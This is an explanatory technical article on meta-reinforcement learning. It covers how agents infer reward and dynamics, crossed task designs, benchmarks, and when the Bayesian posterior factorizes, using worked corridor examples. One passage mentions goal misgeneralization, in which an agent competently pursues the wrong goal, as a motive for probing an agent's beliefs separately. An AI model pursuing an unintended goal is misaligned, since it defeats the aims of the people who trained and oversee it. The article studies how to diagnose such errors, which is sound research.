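# Separating inferred reward from inferred dynamics in meta-reinforcement learning agents

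## What the agent has to infer, and what it means to separate it

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot controller, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more of a numerical reward. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. For instance, a delivery robot in an unfamiliar building does not know which room the parcel is for or how well its wheels grip the floor, and it has to infer both from a short stretch of experience. The room determines what earns reward and the grip determines how the world responds to an action, and an agent can be right about either while being wrong about the other.

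### Tasks and families of tasks

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition function P(s′ | s, a), and a reward function R(s, a). The transition function, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less, and a horizon ends the episode. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects.

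In meta-reinforcement learning, each task is a draw from a probability distribution over Markov decision processes. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, note that the tasks usually share their states and actions and differ in reward function, dynamics or starting state. Many studies vary only one of these. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use a racing game in which the track's slipperiness changes from task to task while the reward for finishing stays the same. The idea of a hidden quantity behind the dynamics goes back at least to Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, whose examples include bats of unknown weight and cups holding unknown amounts of liquid. The hidden parameter is drawn when a task begins and stays fixed until it ends. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris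 held the reward function constant across tasks, so their hidden parameters describe only the dynamics. Separating inferred reward from inferred dynamics only becomes a question when both vary.

### An agent that learns in its memory

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, used a recurrent neural network as the agent. The network carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from one time step to the next. At each step it receives the current state, the previous action, the reward that followed that action and a flag for the end of an episode. It then updates the hidden state and outputs a probability for each action. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights slowly, over many tasks, to raise the total reward across several episodes of the same task. Within a task the weights stay fixed, while the hidden state persists across episodes and resets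 only when a new task begins. Whatever the agent has learned about the current task must therefore be in the hidden state.

The agent receives the reward as an input because the reward function is unknown, and each reward is evidence about it. An ordinary trained policy can act without seeing its rewards.

In one of the original experiments, Duan and colleagues varied both unknowns. They generated random processes with ten states and five actions, drawing the mean rewards from a normal distribution and, separately, the transition probabilities from a flat distribution over all possibilities. Over 10 episodes, RL² collected an average reward of 156.2, against 150.2 for the best of the hand-designed algorithms they compared. Over 100 episodes it fell behind, with 1,913.7 against 1,973.9. These scores show that RL² adapts competently when rewards and dynamics are both unknown, but not how its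 hidden state stores either. Hoppmann and Scholz report that its performance levels off early on simulated locomotion benchmarks. Later memory-based agents, including DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, replace the simpler recurrent network with a transformer, which processes a long stretch of history at once.

### Belief, and a corridor to try it on

An ideal agent would keep a belief, which is the probability distribution over reward functions and transition functions given everything observed so far. Formally, the task's identity is a hidden state that never changes during the task, and the belief is the posterior over that hidden state. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) explain in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference* that the current state and the belief together contain everything in the history that matters for acting well. They also explain that the belief, given a history,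 does not depend on the policy that produced the history. The agent chose its actions without access to the task's identity, so the choices themselves provide no further evidence about it.

Suppose five cells lie in a row, with end A on the left and end B on the right, and the agent starts in the middle. The goal is at one of the two ends. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it first enters the goal and 0 otherwise. Each time it tries to move left or right, it may slip and stay where it is. The probability of this, the slip rate, is either 0.1 or 0.4. The agent observes its position and rewards but not the goal's location or the slip rate, and all four combinations of goal location and slip rate are equally likely at the start.

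Suppose the first attempt to move fails. A slip is four times as likely at a slip rate of 0.4 as at 0.1, so Bayes' rule shifts the belief as follows.

| Task | Belief at the start | Belief after one slip |
|---|---|---|
| Goal at A, slip rate 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Goal at A, slip rate 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Goal at B, slip rate 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Goal at B, slip rate 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The probability of the high slip rate has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, while the probability that the goal is at A is still 0.5. The agent gets some evidence about the slip rate from every attempted move, but it learns where the goal is only when it reaches an end.

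### Why the best agent does not learn everything

Adding the belief to the state gives a new decision process, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Its states are pairs of an ordinary state and a belief, which Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) call hyper-states in *VariBAD*. The reward for an action and the probability of each next state are averages over the belief, which is then updated by Bayes' rule. This process is fully observed, so it has an optimal policy in the ordinary sense, and that policy is Bayes-optimal for the original problem. Computing it exactly is feasible only for very small problems.

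A Bayes-optimal agent explores only as far as exploring raises its expected return, because its objective contains rewards and no term for knowledge. A step that only sharpens the belief brings no reward itself and helps only if the sharper belief leads to a better action later. In the hidden-goal gridworld of Zintgraf and colleagues, the Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible goal cells in order and matches an agent that knows the goal from the second episode on. Posterior sampling, a common shortcut in which the agent guesses a goal, walks straight there and then guesses again, needs six episodes to reach the same performance.

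In the corridor, the agent has to visit an end to find the goal. The best plan at any slip rate is to walk to one end and, if it is empty, walk to the other. A Bayes-optimal agent would therefore spend no steps measuring the slip rate, and would lose nothing by not tracking it. More generally, Beck and colleagues say that the agent needs to identify only those differences between tasks that change the optimal policy.

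A small change to the task makes the slip rate matter. The agent now has eight steps in all, and when it finds an end empty, it is offered a certain reward of 0.5, once, to stop there. Suppose it reaches A after three steps, one of them a slip, and finds nothing. Five steps remain and B is four cells away, so it can still reach B if it slips no more than once. The chance of arriving is 0.92 at the low slip rate and 0.34 at the high one. Given the evidence so far, the low rate has probability 0.36, so the expected value of walking to B is about 0.55, slightly more than the offer. An agent that was certain of the high rate would accept the offer.

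Suppose an observer sees an agent stop at A and take the payment. The agent may have failed to infer from the empty end that the goal must be at B, which is an error about reward. Or it may have located the goal correctly but wrongly believed the floor was too slippery to cross in time, which is an error about dynamics. The two errors produce the same behavior but need different fixes, and at most one of them is "goal misgeneralization", in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. To find out which error occurred, the observer needs a way to examine the agent's beliefs about reward and dynamics separately.

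### Three senses of "separate"

The word covers at least three different properties, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Statistical separation is a property of the tasks and the data. It holds when the correct posterior is a product, meaning that the probability of any goal and slip rate together equals the probability of that goal times the probability of that slip rate. The table above meets this condition, since 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the other rows work the same way.

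Architectural separation means that the agent has distinct modules or distinct latent variables (learned vectors that represent the unknown task), one meant for reward and one for dynamics. An agent can separate inference from action without separating reward from dynamics in this way. Humplik and colleagues, for example, gave their agent a belief network separate from its policy network, but that one belief network handled the whole task description.

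Representational separation means that the trained network carries its beliefs about reward and dynamics in distinct parts of its memory, and that changing one does not change the other. An observer who wants to diagnose the agent at end A needs this kind of separation.

An agent's architecture need not separate reward from dynamics, even when the two are statistically separate. In the corridor, the posterior is the product of a reward posterior and a dynamics posterior, whatever the agent's architecture. RL² keeps everything in a single hidden state, and VariBAD models the task explicitly but uses a single latent variable for both reward and dynamics.

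Splitting an agent's architecture into modules can also fail to split what it represents, though the experiments showing this were not on reinforcement learning agents. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, trained small recurrent networks made of two 25-neuron modules. Each module received its own image of a digit and needed only one bit about the other module's digit, roughly whether it was odd or even. Even with only about one in nine of the possible connections between the modules in place, the modules specialized only weakly in their own digits. Specialization rose sharply only as the connections became very sparse, and strong correlation between the two digits prevented it. If this carries over to reinforcement learning, a designer who trains a two-module agent on tasks where certain goals always come with certain floors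 should not expect the modules to specialize.

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, reached a similar result with a different method. They generated data from a known set of rules and gave the network one module per rule, and the network learned which module to use for each rule. In one of their examples, one module never activated and another covered two rules. Networks did better when the experimenters assigned modules to rules by hand than when the networks had to learn the assignment. The label "dynamics" on an architecture diagram therefore shows what the designer intended a module to do, and someone still has to check what the module does after training.

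A product posterior also doesn't determine how a memory stores it. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a joint representation, which tracks every combination of the unknowns, from a factored one, which keeps each unknown in its own subspace at right angles to the others. In the corridor, a joint memory would hold the four numbers in a column of the table, and a factored memory would hold two, the probability of A and the probability of the high slip rate. Both are accurate, and a probe, meaning a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the network's internal state, would recover the probability of A from either one, because that probability is the sum of two of the four joint numbers.

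Joint and factored memories respond differently to edits. At the start, when the belief is 0.25 on each task, adding 0.25 to both A rows and subtracting 0.25 from both B rows makes the joint memory certain of A. After one slip, the same edit produces 0.35, 0.65, −0.15 and 0.15, which is not a valid belief because one number is negative. The probes would not detect the error, since they would still return certainty about A and an unchanged 0.8 for the high slip rate. In a factored memory, the edit "set the goal to A" works the same way whatever the slip belief is.

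Transformers trained to predict the next symbol in a sequence have so far mostly learned the factored kind, even without modules to encourage it. Shai and colleagues trained theirs on sequences that combined five hidden processes. A joint representation would vary in 242 dimensions and a factored one in 10. The networks' activity settled at about 10, even in versions wide enough for the joint form. The researchers also made the processes slightly dependent, so that the correct posterior no longer factored and a factored memory lost information. The networks still began with a factored memory and added dimensions only later.

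Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, went on to edit the memory. Their transformer predicted the joint output of two simple random machines that feed each other, and a linear probe recovered the belief about each machine almost perfectly. They treated this as only correlational evidence, and then overwrote the belief about one machine with a belief from a different history. The network's predictions moved about 98 percent of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the edited pair of beliefs. The method did not work on every process they tried.

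The same may not hold for a meta-reinforcement learning agent. A network that predicts the next symbol needs every belief that bears on that symbol. RL² trains only for reward, and in the plain corridor, without the offer, the slip rate does not affect the best action. The correct posterior there factors exactly into two beliefs, but an agent could act perfectly without keeping the belief about the slip rate in memory.

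## Designing tasks in which reward and dynamics vary independently

Suppose the slip rate in the corridor is 0.1 whenever the goal is at A and 0.4 whenever the goal is at B. An agent trained on such tasks needs only one belief, about which of the two situations it is in. It can correctly treat a slip on the first move as evidence that the goal is at B, because Bayes' rule starts from how often each situation occurs.

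If the slip rate always predicts the goal's location, no test on those tasks could show whether the agent distinguishes the two. Probes for each would give matching results, and an agent with two separate beliefs would behave exactly like an agent with one. A tester could break the pattern by putting the goal at A on a slippery floor, where it had always been at B. If the agent still heads for B, the tester learns that it used the floor as a cue, but not whether it would have learned to separate goal from slip rate if its training tasks had required it.

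The remedy is a crossed task distribution, in which the designer draws reward and dynamics parameters independently, so every goal can occur with every slip rate.

### Three designs on one grid

Four goals and four friction settings make 16 combinations. A crossed design uses all 16 equally often. A confounded design uses only four, with one friction setting for each goal. A partly crossed design pairs each goal with several friction settings but not all.

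| Design | Combinations in training | Frictions per goal | What friction tells about the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 16 | 4 | 0 bits |
| Partly crossed | 12 | 3 | 0.42 bits |
| Partly crossed | 8 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Confounded | 4 | 1 | 2 bits |

The last column gives the mutual information between the two parameters, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Two bits are enough to identify one of four goals. If there are n goals and n frictions, and each value of one parameter occurs equally often with k values of the other, the mutual information is log₂(n/k).

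Testing an agent on new combinations requires keeping some out of training, which makes the design partly crossed. Each omission gives the agent some information about the goal from the friction, or the reverse. In the 12-combination design, an agent that knows the friction can rule out one of the four goals. Omitting one combination from each row and column of the grid keeps this dependence weak, and a larger grid weakens it further. The same scheme on a 20 by 20 grid leaves only 0.07 bits of mutual information between friction and goal. Omitting a block, such as every distant goal on a slippery floor, teaches the agent that slippery floors mean nearby goals.

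### Measuring the correlation

For unequal frequencies, the general formula is

I(G; D) = Σ p(g, d) log₂ [ p(g, d) / (p(g) p(d)) ],

where g runs over the goals and d over the dynamics settings. Suppose the corridor tasks occur in these proportions.

| | Slip rate 0.1 | Slip rate 0.4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal at A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Goal at B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

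If the goal and the slip rate were independent, each cell would have probability 0.25. Each of the two common cells contributes 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25), or 0.271, and each of the two rare cells contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or −0.132. The mutual information is therefore 0.28 bits, out of a possible 1. Even at that level, an agent that guessed the goal from the slip rate alone would be right four times in five.

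The designer should measure whether reward and dynamics are independent in the tasks the agent actually trains on. Suppose someone draws 20 tasks once, each with a random goal position and a random friction from a continuous range. The draws are independent, but every friction value in the training set occurs with exactly one goal, so a network that memorized the 20 pairs could use friction as a perfect cue to the goal. Drawing a fresh task for every training run avoids this, as does choosing a few values of each parameter and combining them all. *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer with Disentangled Task Representation of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) took the second approach, with 20 target speeds and 20 physics settings for a simulated cheetah.

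### New combinations and new values

A test task can combine a goal and a friction level that the agent saw in training but never together, or it can use a goal or friction level that never occurred in training. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (Perez, Such and Karaletsos, 2020) calls success on new combinations "weak" generalization and success on new values "strong" generalization.

New combinations of familiar reward and dynamics values test separation better than new values do. The agent has already practiced recognizing each value, so the only new demand is using the two beliefs together. If it does much worse than on the trained combinations, it has probably learned some combinations as wholes. Results on a new value are harder to interpret. An agent that keeps reward and dynamics perfectly separate may still fail because the friction is twice as high as any it has met. Success is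 also ambiguous, since an agent that mixes the two may cope well with a friction halfway between two familiar ones.

Wu and colleagues also describe a test that combines the two. The agent first experiences a new value in a single task, then has to handle that value alongside other goals without further practice. The single task gives it a chance to recognize the value, and the rest of the test measures whether it can recombine what it learned.

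### Twenty mazes, twenty errands

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesized Policies for Transfer and Adaptation across Tasks and Environments*, ran both kinds of test on 400 combinations of maze and task. They built 20 mazes of 16 by 16 cells that look alike but connect differently. Each maze contains five colored blocks, and the agent has to pick up two of them in a set order, such as red and then blue, which makes 20 possible tasks. The maze fixes the dynamics, because its walls determine where a step leads, and the task fixes the reward. They trained on 144 combinations, chosen at random with the constraint that every maze and every task appeared at least once, and tested on the other 256.

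The agent, SynPo, learns one vector for each maze and one for each errand. A small network turns a pair of these vectors into weights, which are used to combine a shared set of matrices into a policy for that maze and errand. The same matrices, combined using different weights, predict the reward. Two additional training losses encourage the vectors to be distinctive by training one classifier to identify the maze from features of the agent's path and another to identify the errand. The agent learned mostly by imitating expert demonstrations.

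| Method | Success on trained combinations | Success on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| SynPo | 83.3% | 82.1% |
| Ordinary network that receives both vectors | 69.0% | 66.1% |
| Version of SynPo that ignores the maze | 64.1% | 41.5% |
| One module per maze and one per errand | 50.9% | 30.4% |

SynPo's success rate fell by only about one percentage point on new combinations. The ordinary network's fell by about three, but it also trained with the additional losses and did worse without them. Those losses may therefore explain SynPo's small drop better than its way of mixing matrices does, although SynPo succeeded more often overall. The success rate of the agent with dedicated modules fell by 20 points, and its results varied widely between training runs.

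On a smaller grid of 10 mazes by 10 errands, success rose as training included a larger share of the combinations, but the gains slowed once that share reached about 40 percent. On the full grid, further training with reinforcement learning raised SynPo's success on new combinations to 96 percent.

An agent that recombines familiar values almost without loss can still do badly on new ones. Hu and colleagues trained SynPo on 10 mazes and 10 errands, then let it learn vectors for the other 10 of each from a few demonstrations while the rest of the network stayed fixed. For the easier version of this test, their results table lists success rates of 50.5 percent for new mazes with familiar errands, 21.5 percent for familiar mazes with new errands, and 13.5 percent when both were new, although a figure caption seems to rank the first two the other way round.

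Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about inference. Hu and colleagues told the agent which maze and which errand it faced, so it had to act on two separate descriptions but not infer them from experience. The agent could also see part of the maze through a 3 by 3 window around its position, which probably explains how the version that ignored the maze's identity still succeeded on 41.5 percent of new combinations. When Hu and colleagues shrank the window to a single cell, that version's success rate fell to 6.1 percent, compared with 76.8 percent for SynPo.

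They repeated the comparison in THOR, a simulator of realistic indoor scenes, with 19 scenes and 21 tasks such as putting a cabbage in the fridge. SynPo succeeded on 55.6 percent of the scene-task combinations it had trained on and 35.4 percent of new ones. A version that ignored the scene's identity succeeded on 33.3 percent of new ones, so knowing the identity helped little when the agent could already see the room.

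### What common benchmarks vary

Few standard benchmarks would support such an experiment. Perez and colleagues built new tasks because they observed that meta-reinforcement learning studies of simulated robots typically vary either the reward or the dynamics, but not both.

| Benchmark | What changes in the reward | What changes in the dynamics | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntDir, HalfCheetahDir | Running direction | Nothing | No |
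| HalfCheetahVel | Target speed | Nothing | No |
| Walker | Nothing | Physical parameters | No |
| Meta-World ML10, ML45 | Manipulation job | Objects and how they move | No |
| CARL | A few settings | Most settings | If the user crosses them |
| CompoSuite | Objective | Arm, object, obstacle | Yes |

The tasks in the first three rows run on MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Zintgraf and colleagues tested VariBAD on AntDir, HalfCheetahDir, HalfCheetahVel and Walker. Their versions of the two direction benchmarks each have only two tasks, forward and backward. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) notes that the direction and velocity tasks require no inference about transitions. An agent can therefore do well on all four benchmarks without having to infer both a reward function and a transition function in the same task.

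ML10 and ML45 have 10 and 45 training tasks for a robot arm, respectively, and five test tasks each. You and Kurniawati explain that the test tasks require the agent to adapt to unseen transitions and unseen rewards. Each task, such as closing a drawer, has its own objects and its own reward, so transitions and rewards change together. When an agent fails a test task, the score doesn't show which of the two it inferred incorrectly.

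CARL is a library of well-known environments with adjustable settings, called context features. *CARL* (Benjamins, Eimer et al., 2021) counts 131 of them, and reports that 98 percent influence the dynamics and 5 percent shape the reward. These percentages add up to 103, so at least 3 percent of the settings do both and cannot be used to vary reward or dynamics alone. CARL's version of Fetch, in which a simulated robot has to reach a target, is a good place to start because the user can adjust both the target distance and the ground friction. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer et al., 2022) stresses that users define the training and test distributions themselves. Games that generate their levels at random don't give users this control, and often the only description of a level is its random seed.

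CompoSuite combines each of four robot arms with each of four objects, four obstacles and four objectives, giving 256 manipulation tasks. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) uses it, along with a public dataset of a million recorded transitions per task. The experimenter can tell the agent which elements a task contains, but the task tests inference only if the agent has to work them out itself.

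The choice of held-out tasks also matters. *A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024) trains on 240 CompoSuite tasks and holds out the 16 that pair the Panda arm with a wall in front of the object. This leaves only 0.07 bits of mutual information between arm and obstacle in the training tasks, but both are part of the dynamics. To test reward against dynamics, an experimenter would instead hold out a combination of arm and objective, such as every task in which the Panda arm has to push.

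### Choosing ranges, evidence and numbers

Crossing parameters achieves little if one of them doesn't affect the best action. In the corridor with the 0.5 offer, the agent that finds A empty with five steps left should walk on to B if the slip rate is low (a 0.92 chance of arriving) and take the offer if it is high (a 0.34 chance). Mistaking the low rate for the high one lowers expected reward by 0.42, and the opposite mistake lowers it by 0.16. With slip rates of 0.1 and 0.2 instead, the agent would have a 0.74 chance of arriving even at the higher rate, so it should walk on at either rate and would gain nothing at that point from telling them apart.

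In a larger problem, a designer can check the range by training one agent for each dynamics setting and then running each agent in the other settings. If returns barely drop, the range is too narrow. The same check works for the reward. A range can also be too wide. With a slip rate of 0.9, the agent would reach an end of the corridor within eight steps less than one time in five, so it would usually learn nothing about the goal.

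The agent's experience must also contain evidence about each parameter, preferably without any single observation revealing its value. Wu and colleagues give the example of a robot that pushes objects of different weights and sees them only through a camera. No single image shows an object's weight, but how the object moves after a push does. If all heavy objects were red, the agent could tell the weight from one image and would have nothing to infer. Evidence about the reward can arrive late. In CompoSuite, the agent earns its first rewards for reaching and gripping the object whatever the objective, so those rewards do not help it identify its objective.

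The number of combinations needed depends partly on the agent. Perez and colleagues consider three factors with ten values each, or 1,000 combinations. They argue that an agent with a separate latent variable for each factor can generalize from 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 variations, while an agent with one shared variable needs data from a sizable fraction of the 1,000. The maze results suggest that the additive count is too low. For 10 mazes and 10 errands, that count is 20 combinations, but SynPo's gains slowed only at around 40, even though SynPo did not have to infer anything.

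Even in a fully crossed design, the dynamics can affect how much the agent learns about the reward. If the agent in the crossed corridor heads straight for one end, it arrives within two steps with probability 0.81 at the low slip rate and 0.36 at the high one, so after two steps it is much more likely to know where the goal is on the less slippery floor. Comparing its goal beliefs across floors at that point would show a difference even if the agent kept its beliefs about reward and dynamics separate. The comparison is fair only between runs in which the agent has visited the same cells.

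## Computing the correct posterior, and when it splits in two

A crossed task distribution makes reward and dynamics independent before the agent has taken a step. In the corridor, they stay independent even though the agent learns about both from the same experience. Each new position is evidence only about the slip rate, and each reward is evidence only about the goal, so the correct belief remains, throughout the task, the product of a belief about the slip rate and a belief about the goal.

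### Why the evidence divides

Let g stand for the reward parameters and d for the dynamics parameters. After a history h, the agent is in state s and takes action a, then observes the next state s′ and a reward r. In a task with parameters g and d, the probability of that step is

π(a | h) × P(s′ | s, a, d) × R(r | s, a, s′, g).

The first factor is the policy's probability of choosing the action, the second is the transition function, and the third is the reward function, written as a probability so that rewards can be noisy. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior p(g, d) by these factors for every step so far, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

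The policy's factor contains neither g nor d, since the agent chooses its actions without knowing them. It therefore has the same value for every task, and rescaling removes it. The starting state drops out for the same reason if every task starts in the same way. With an independent prior, p(g, d) = p(g) p(d), what remains is

p(g, d | h) ∝ [ p(d) ∏ P(s′ | s, a, d) ] × [ p(g) ∏ R(r | s, a, s′, g) ],

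where each product runs over the steps so far. There is no g in the first bracket and no d in the second. Rescaling each bracket separately gives a dynamics posterior and a reward posterior, and multiplying them gives the joint posterior exactly, after any number of steps.

Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013) proved a stronger version in *Model based Bayesian Exploration* for small tasks that a table can describe. Their prior gives every state-action pair its own transition and reward probabilities, all independent of one another. These remain independent after any amount of experience, and the agent learns by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state and to each reward.

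Separating reward from dynamics does not require that much independence, under which a slip in one cell would give no information about the next. All the corridor's cells share a single slip rate, and the posterior still splits because the slip rate appears only in the transition factors. The split would fail if a parameter appeared in both the reward and transition factors. For example, if a robot's reward included an energy penalty that depended directly on how well the floor gripped its wheels, every penalty would be evidence about the floor.

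### The corridor in numbers

Now suppose the reward is noisy. Each end of the corridor can give a reward only when the agent first enters it. It gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 if it is the goal and with probability 0.2 if it is not. The agent starts in the middle, tries to move left three times, slips once, reaches A and receives a reward.

At a slip rate of 0.4, one slip and two successful moves have probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144. At a slip rate of 0.1, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. The cells between the ends never give a reward, so the zero rewards observed there carry no information.

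| Task | Prior | Probability of the moves | Probability of the payoff | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal at A, slip rate 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.081 | 0.8 | 0.288 |
| Goal at A, slip rate 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.144 | 0.8 | 0.512 |
| Goal at B, slip rate 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.081 | 0.2 | 0.072 |
| Goal at B, slip rate 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.144 | 0.2 | 0.128 |

Adding the rows in pairs gives a belief of 0.64 in the high slip rate and 0.8 in a goal at A, both up from 0.5. Their product is 0.512, which matches the second row. An agent could reach the same answer without the table by updating the two beliefs separately. Updating on the moves alone gives a slip belief of 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.081) = 0.64, and updating on the payoff alone gives a goal belief of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8.

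### When the prior ties goal to floor

Now suppose slippery floors usually come with a goal at A. The agent's moves and payoff are the same as before, but the prior is different.

| | Prior | After the moves | After the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal at A, slip rate 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.105 |
| Goal at A, slip rate 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.744 |
| Goal at B, slip rate 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.288 | 0.105 |
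| Goal at B, slip rate 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.128 | 0.047 |
| Total for goal at A | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Total for slip rate 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

The moves raise the belief in A to 0.58 before the agent has seen any reward. The payoff then raises the belief in A to 0.85 and the belief in the high slip rate from 0.64 to 0.79, although a payoff has no physical connection with the floor.

The order of the two updates matters for prediction. In You and Kurniawati's general scheme, the agent first uses the next state to revise its joint belief, then uses the revised belief to predict the reward. Here, observing the slip raises the predicted chance of a payoff at A from 0.50 to 0.55. With an independent prior, that chance would stay at 0.50, and the agent could predict rewards without using its dynamics belief. You and Kurniawati assume an independent prior in their own agent, whose linear task models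 make the two-part update exact.

Multiplying the two totals in the last column gives 0.67 for the combination of A and 0.4, but the correct figure is 0.74. An agent that stores only the two totals loses the connection between them and is less certain than it should be, with 1.35 bits of uncertainty instead of the correct posterior's 1.20. When a task description had several components, Humplik and colleagues' belief network also treated them as independent, which they expected to overstate the uncertainty.

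When two parameters have two values each, a ratio measures the connection between them. Here it is the product of the probabilities of the two favored combinations (goal A with slip rate 0.4, goal B with slip rate 0.1) divided by the product of the other two. In the prior it is 0.4 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 16, and it is still 16 after the moves and after the payoff. Each transition factor multiplies one term in the numerator and one in the denominator by the same amount, as does each reward factor, so they cancel. Evidence that splits into these two kinds of factor therefore can't create or remove a connection between goal and slip rate. If the two are independent in the prior, the ratio starts at 1 and stays there.

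A designer can accidentally introduce a connection between reward and dynamics through the way the agent stores its belief. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) handles continuous environments with an ensemble of N learned models, each with its own weight. After every step, the method multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the next state and reward. If the reward and transition functions are both unknown, each weight applies to a pair of them. For example, an ensemble might contain one model with the goal at A and a slip rate of 0.4, and another with the goal at B and a slip rate of 0.1. The three moves would then raise the belief in A to 0.64, even if the real tasks were fully crossed. Using separate weights for the reward models and the transition models would avoid this.

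### Hidden states and missing rewards

The derivation also assumed that the agent sees every state. We now go back to the independent prior and the original reward, which is always 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, but the agent can no longer see its position. It tries to move left twice and receives no reward. Either the goal is at B, or the goal is at A and the agent slipped on the way.

| Task | Probability of no reward | Posterior |
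|---|---|---|
| Goal at A, slip rate 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Goal at A, slip rate 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Goal at B, slip rate 0.1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Goal at B, slip rate 0.4 | 1 | 0.35 |

The two parameters are no longer independent, since the ratio has moved from 1 to 3.4. The overall belief in the high slip rate is 0.58, but if the agent later learned that the goal was at A, that belief should rise to 0.77, because a slip would then be the only explanation for the missing reward. If the agent had seen its position, it would have known whether it slipped, and it could not have learned anything more about the slip rate from the missing reward.

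When states are hidden, two separate beliefs are no longer enough. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the general solution, in which the agent keeps one joint posterior over the model's parameters and the true physical state.

The posterior can still split when rewards are delayed or summed. Perez and colleagues write the probability of an episode's return as a product of one reward term per step, which requires the agent to see each reward. An agent that sees only the total at the end cannot update its reward belief step by step. But if it has seen and remembered the states it passed through, the probability of the total depends on those states, the actions and g, and not on d, so the posterior still splits, only later. The same is true of a reward that arrives a fixed number of steps late. A total combined with hidden states makes the two beliefs dependent, as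 does a delay whose length depends on the dynamics, since the waiting time is then evidence about d.

If the agent never sees a reward, an independent prior leaves its goal belief where it started, at 0.5 in the corridor. The posterior is still a product, but it doesn't help the agent find the goal. With the correlated prior, the belief in A would reach 0.58 and could go higher as the agent gathered more evidence about the floor. So if the goal belief changes without any reward, either the training tasks were correlated or the agent's update is wrong.

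### Actions chosen by someone who knew the task

The policy's factor dropped out because the agent did not know the task. Recorded data often come from a person or a trained agent that did know it. The factor is then π(a | h, g, d), which depends on the task and so stays in the formula.

An informed expert's action can make an observer's beliefs about the goal and the slip rate dependent, even when the prior treats them as independent. Suppose the expert is at end A with five steps left and is offered 0.5 to stop. If the goal is at A, it stops and collects its reward. If the goal is at B, it walks on when the slip rate is 0.1, but takes the offer when the slip rate is 0.4, because it then has only a 0.34 chance of getting there. An observer who sees it stop, but not what it receives, should assign a probability of one third to each of the three remaining tasks. The probability that the goal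 is at A and the probability that the slip rate is 0.4 are then both two thirds, but their joint probability is one third, not the four ninths that independence would give.

That inference is correct for an observer watching an expert, but it is wrong when an agent trained on the expert's data applies it to its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, so in the expert's data the choice of box reveals the prize's location. An agent that imitates the expert without knowing where the prize is picks a box at random. If it then conditions on its own choice as it would on the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in whichever box it picked.

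The correct update leaves out the factor for the agent's own action and keeps the factor for its result. Ortega and colleagues express this by treating the agent's actions as interventions, meaning choices that the hidden parameters did not cause. The belief should still be one half before the box is open.

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a transformer that learns to predict the best action from a record of interactions. The paper calls data "compliant" when each action depends only on the current state and the earlier data, not on the hidden task. It proves that, if the transformer fits its training distribution exactly, two compliant sources that cover the same possibilities lead to the same predictions. So a random policy and a learning algorithm that started with no knowledge of the task would be interchangeable as sources.

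Expert data affect training differently from these. In an experiment on bandits, which are tasks with a single state and several actions of unknown payoff, a transformer trained with added expert data treated new records like a method suited to records rich in expert choices, while the version trained without expert data still resembled posterior sampling. This complicates measuring an agent's reward belief, because the agent may have learned to treat how often an action appears as evidence of its value.

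### Learning the update from recorded data

So far the reward and transition functions for each value of g and d have been known. A meta-reinforcement learning agent usually has to learn its belief update from training tasks, and the data may not determine the correct update. Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar studied this problem in *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using the training logs of ordinary reinforcement learning agents, each trained on one task. They trained a variant of VariBAD on these logs without letting it interact with the training tasks.

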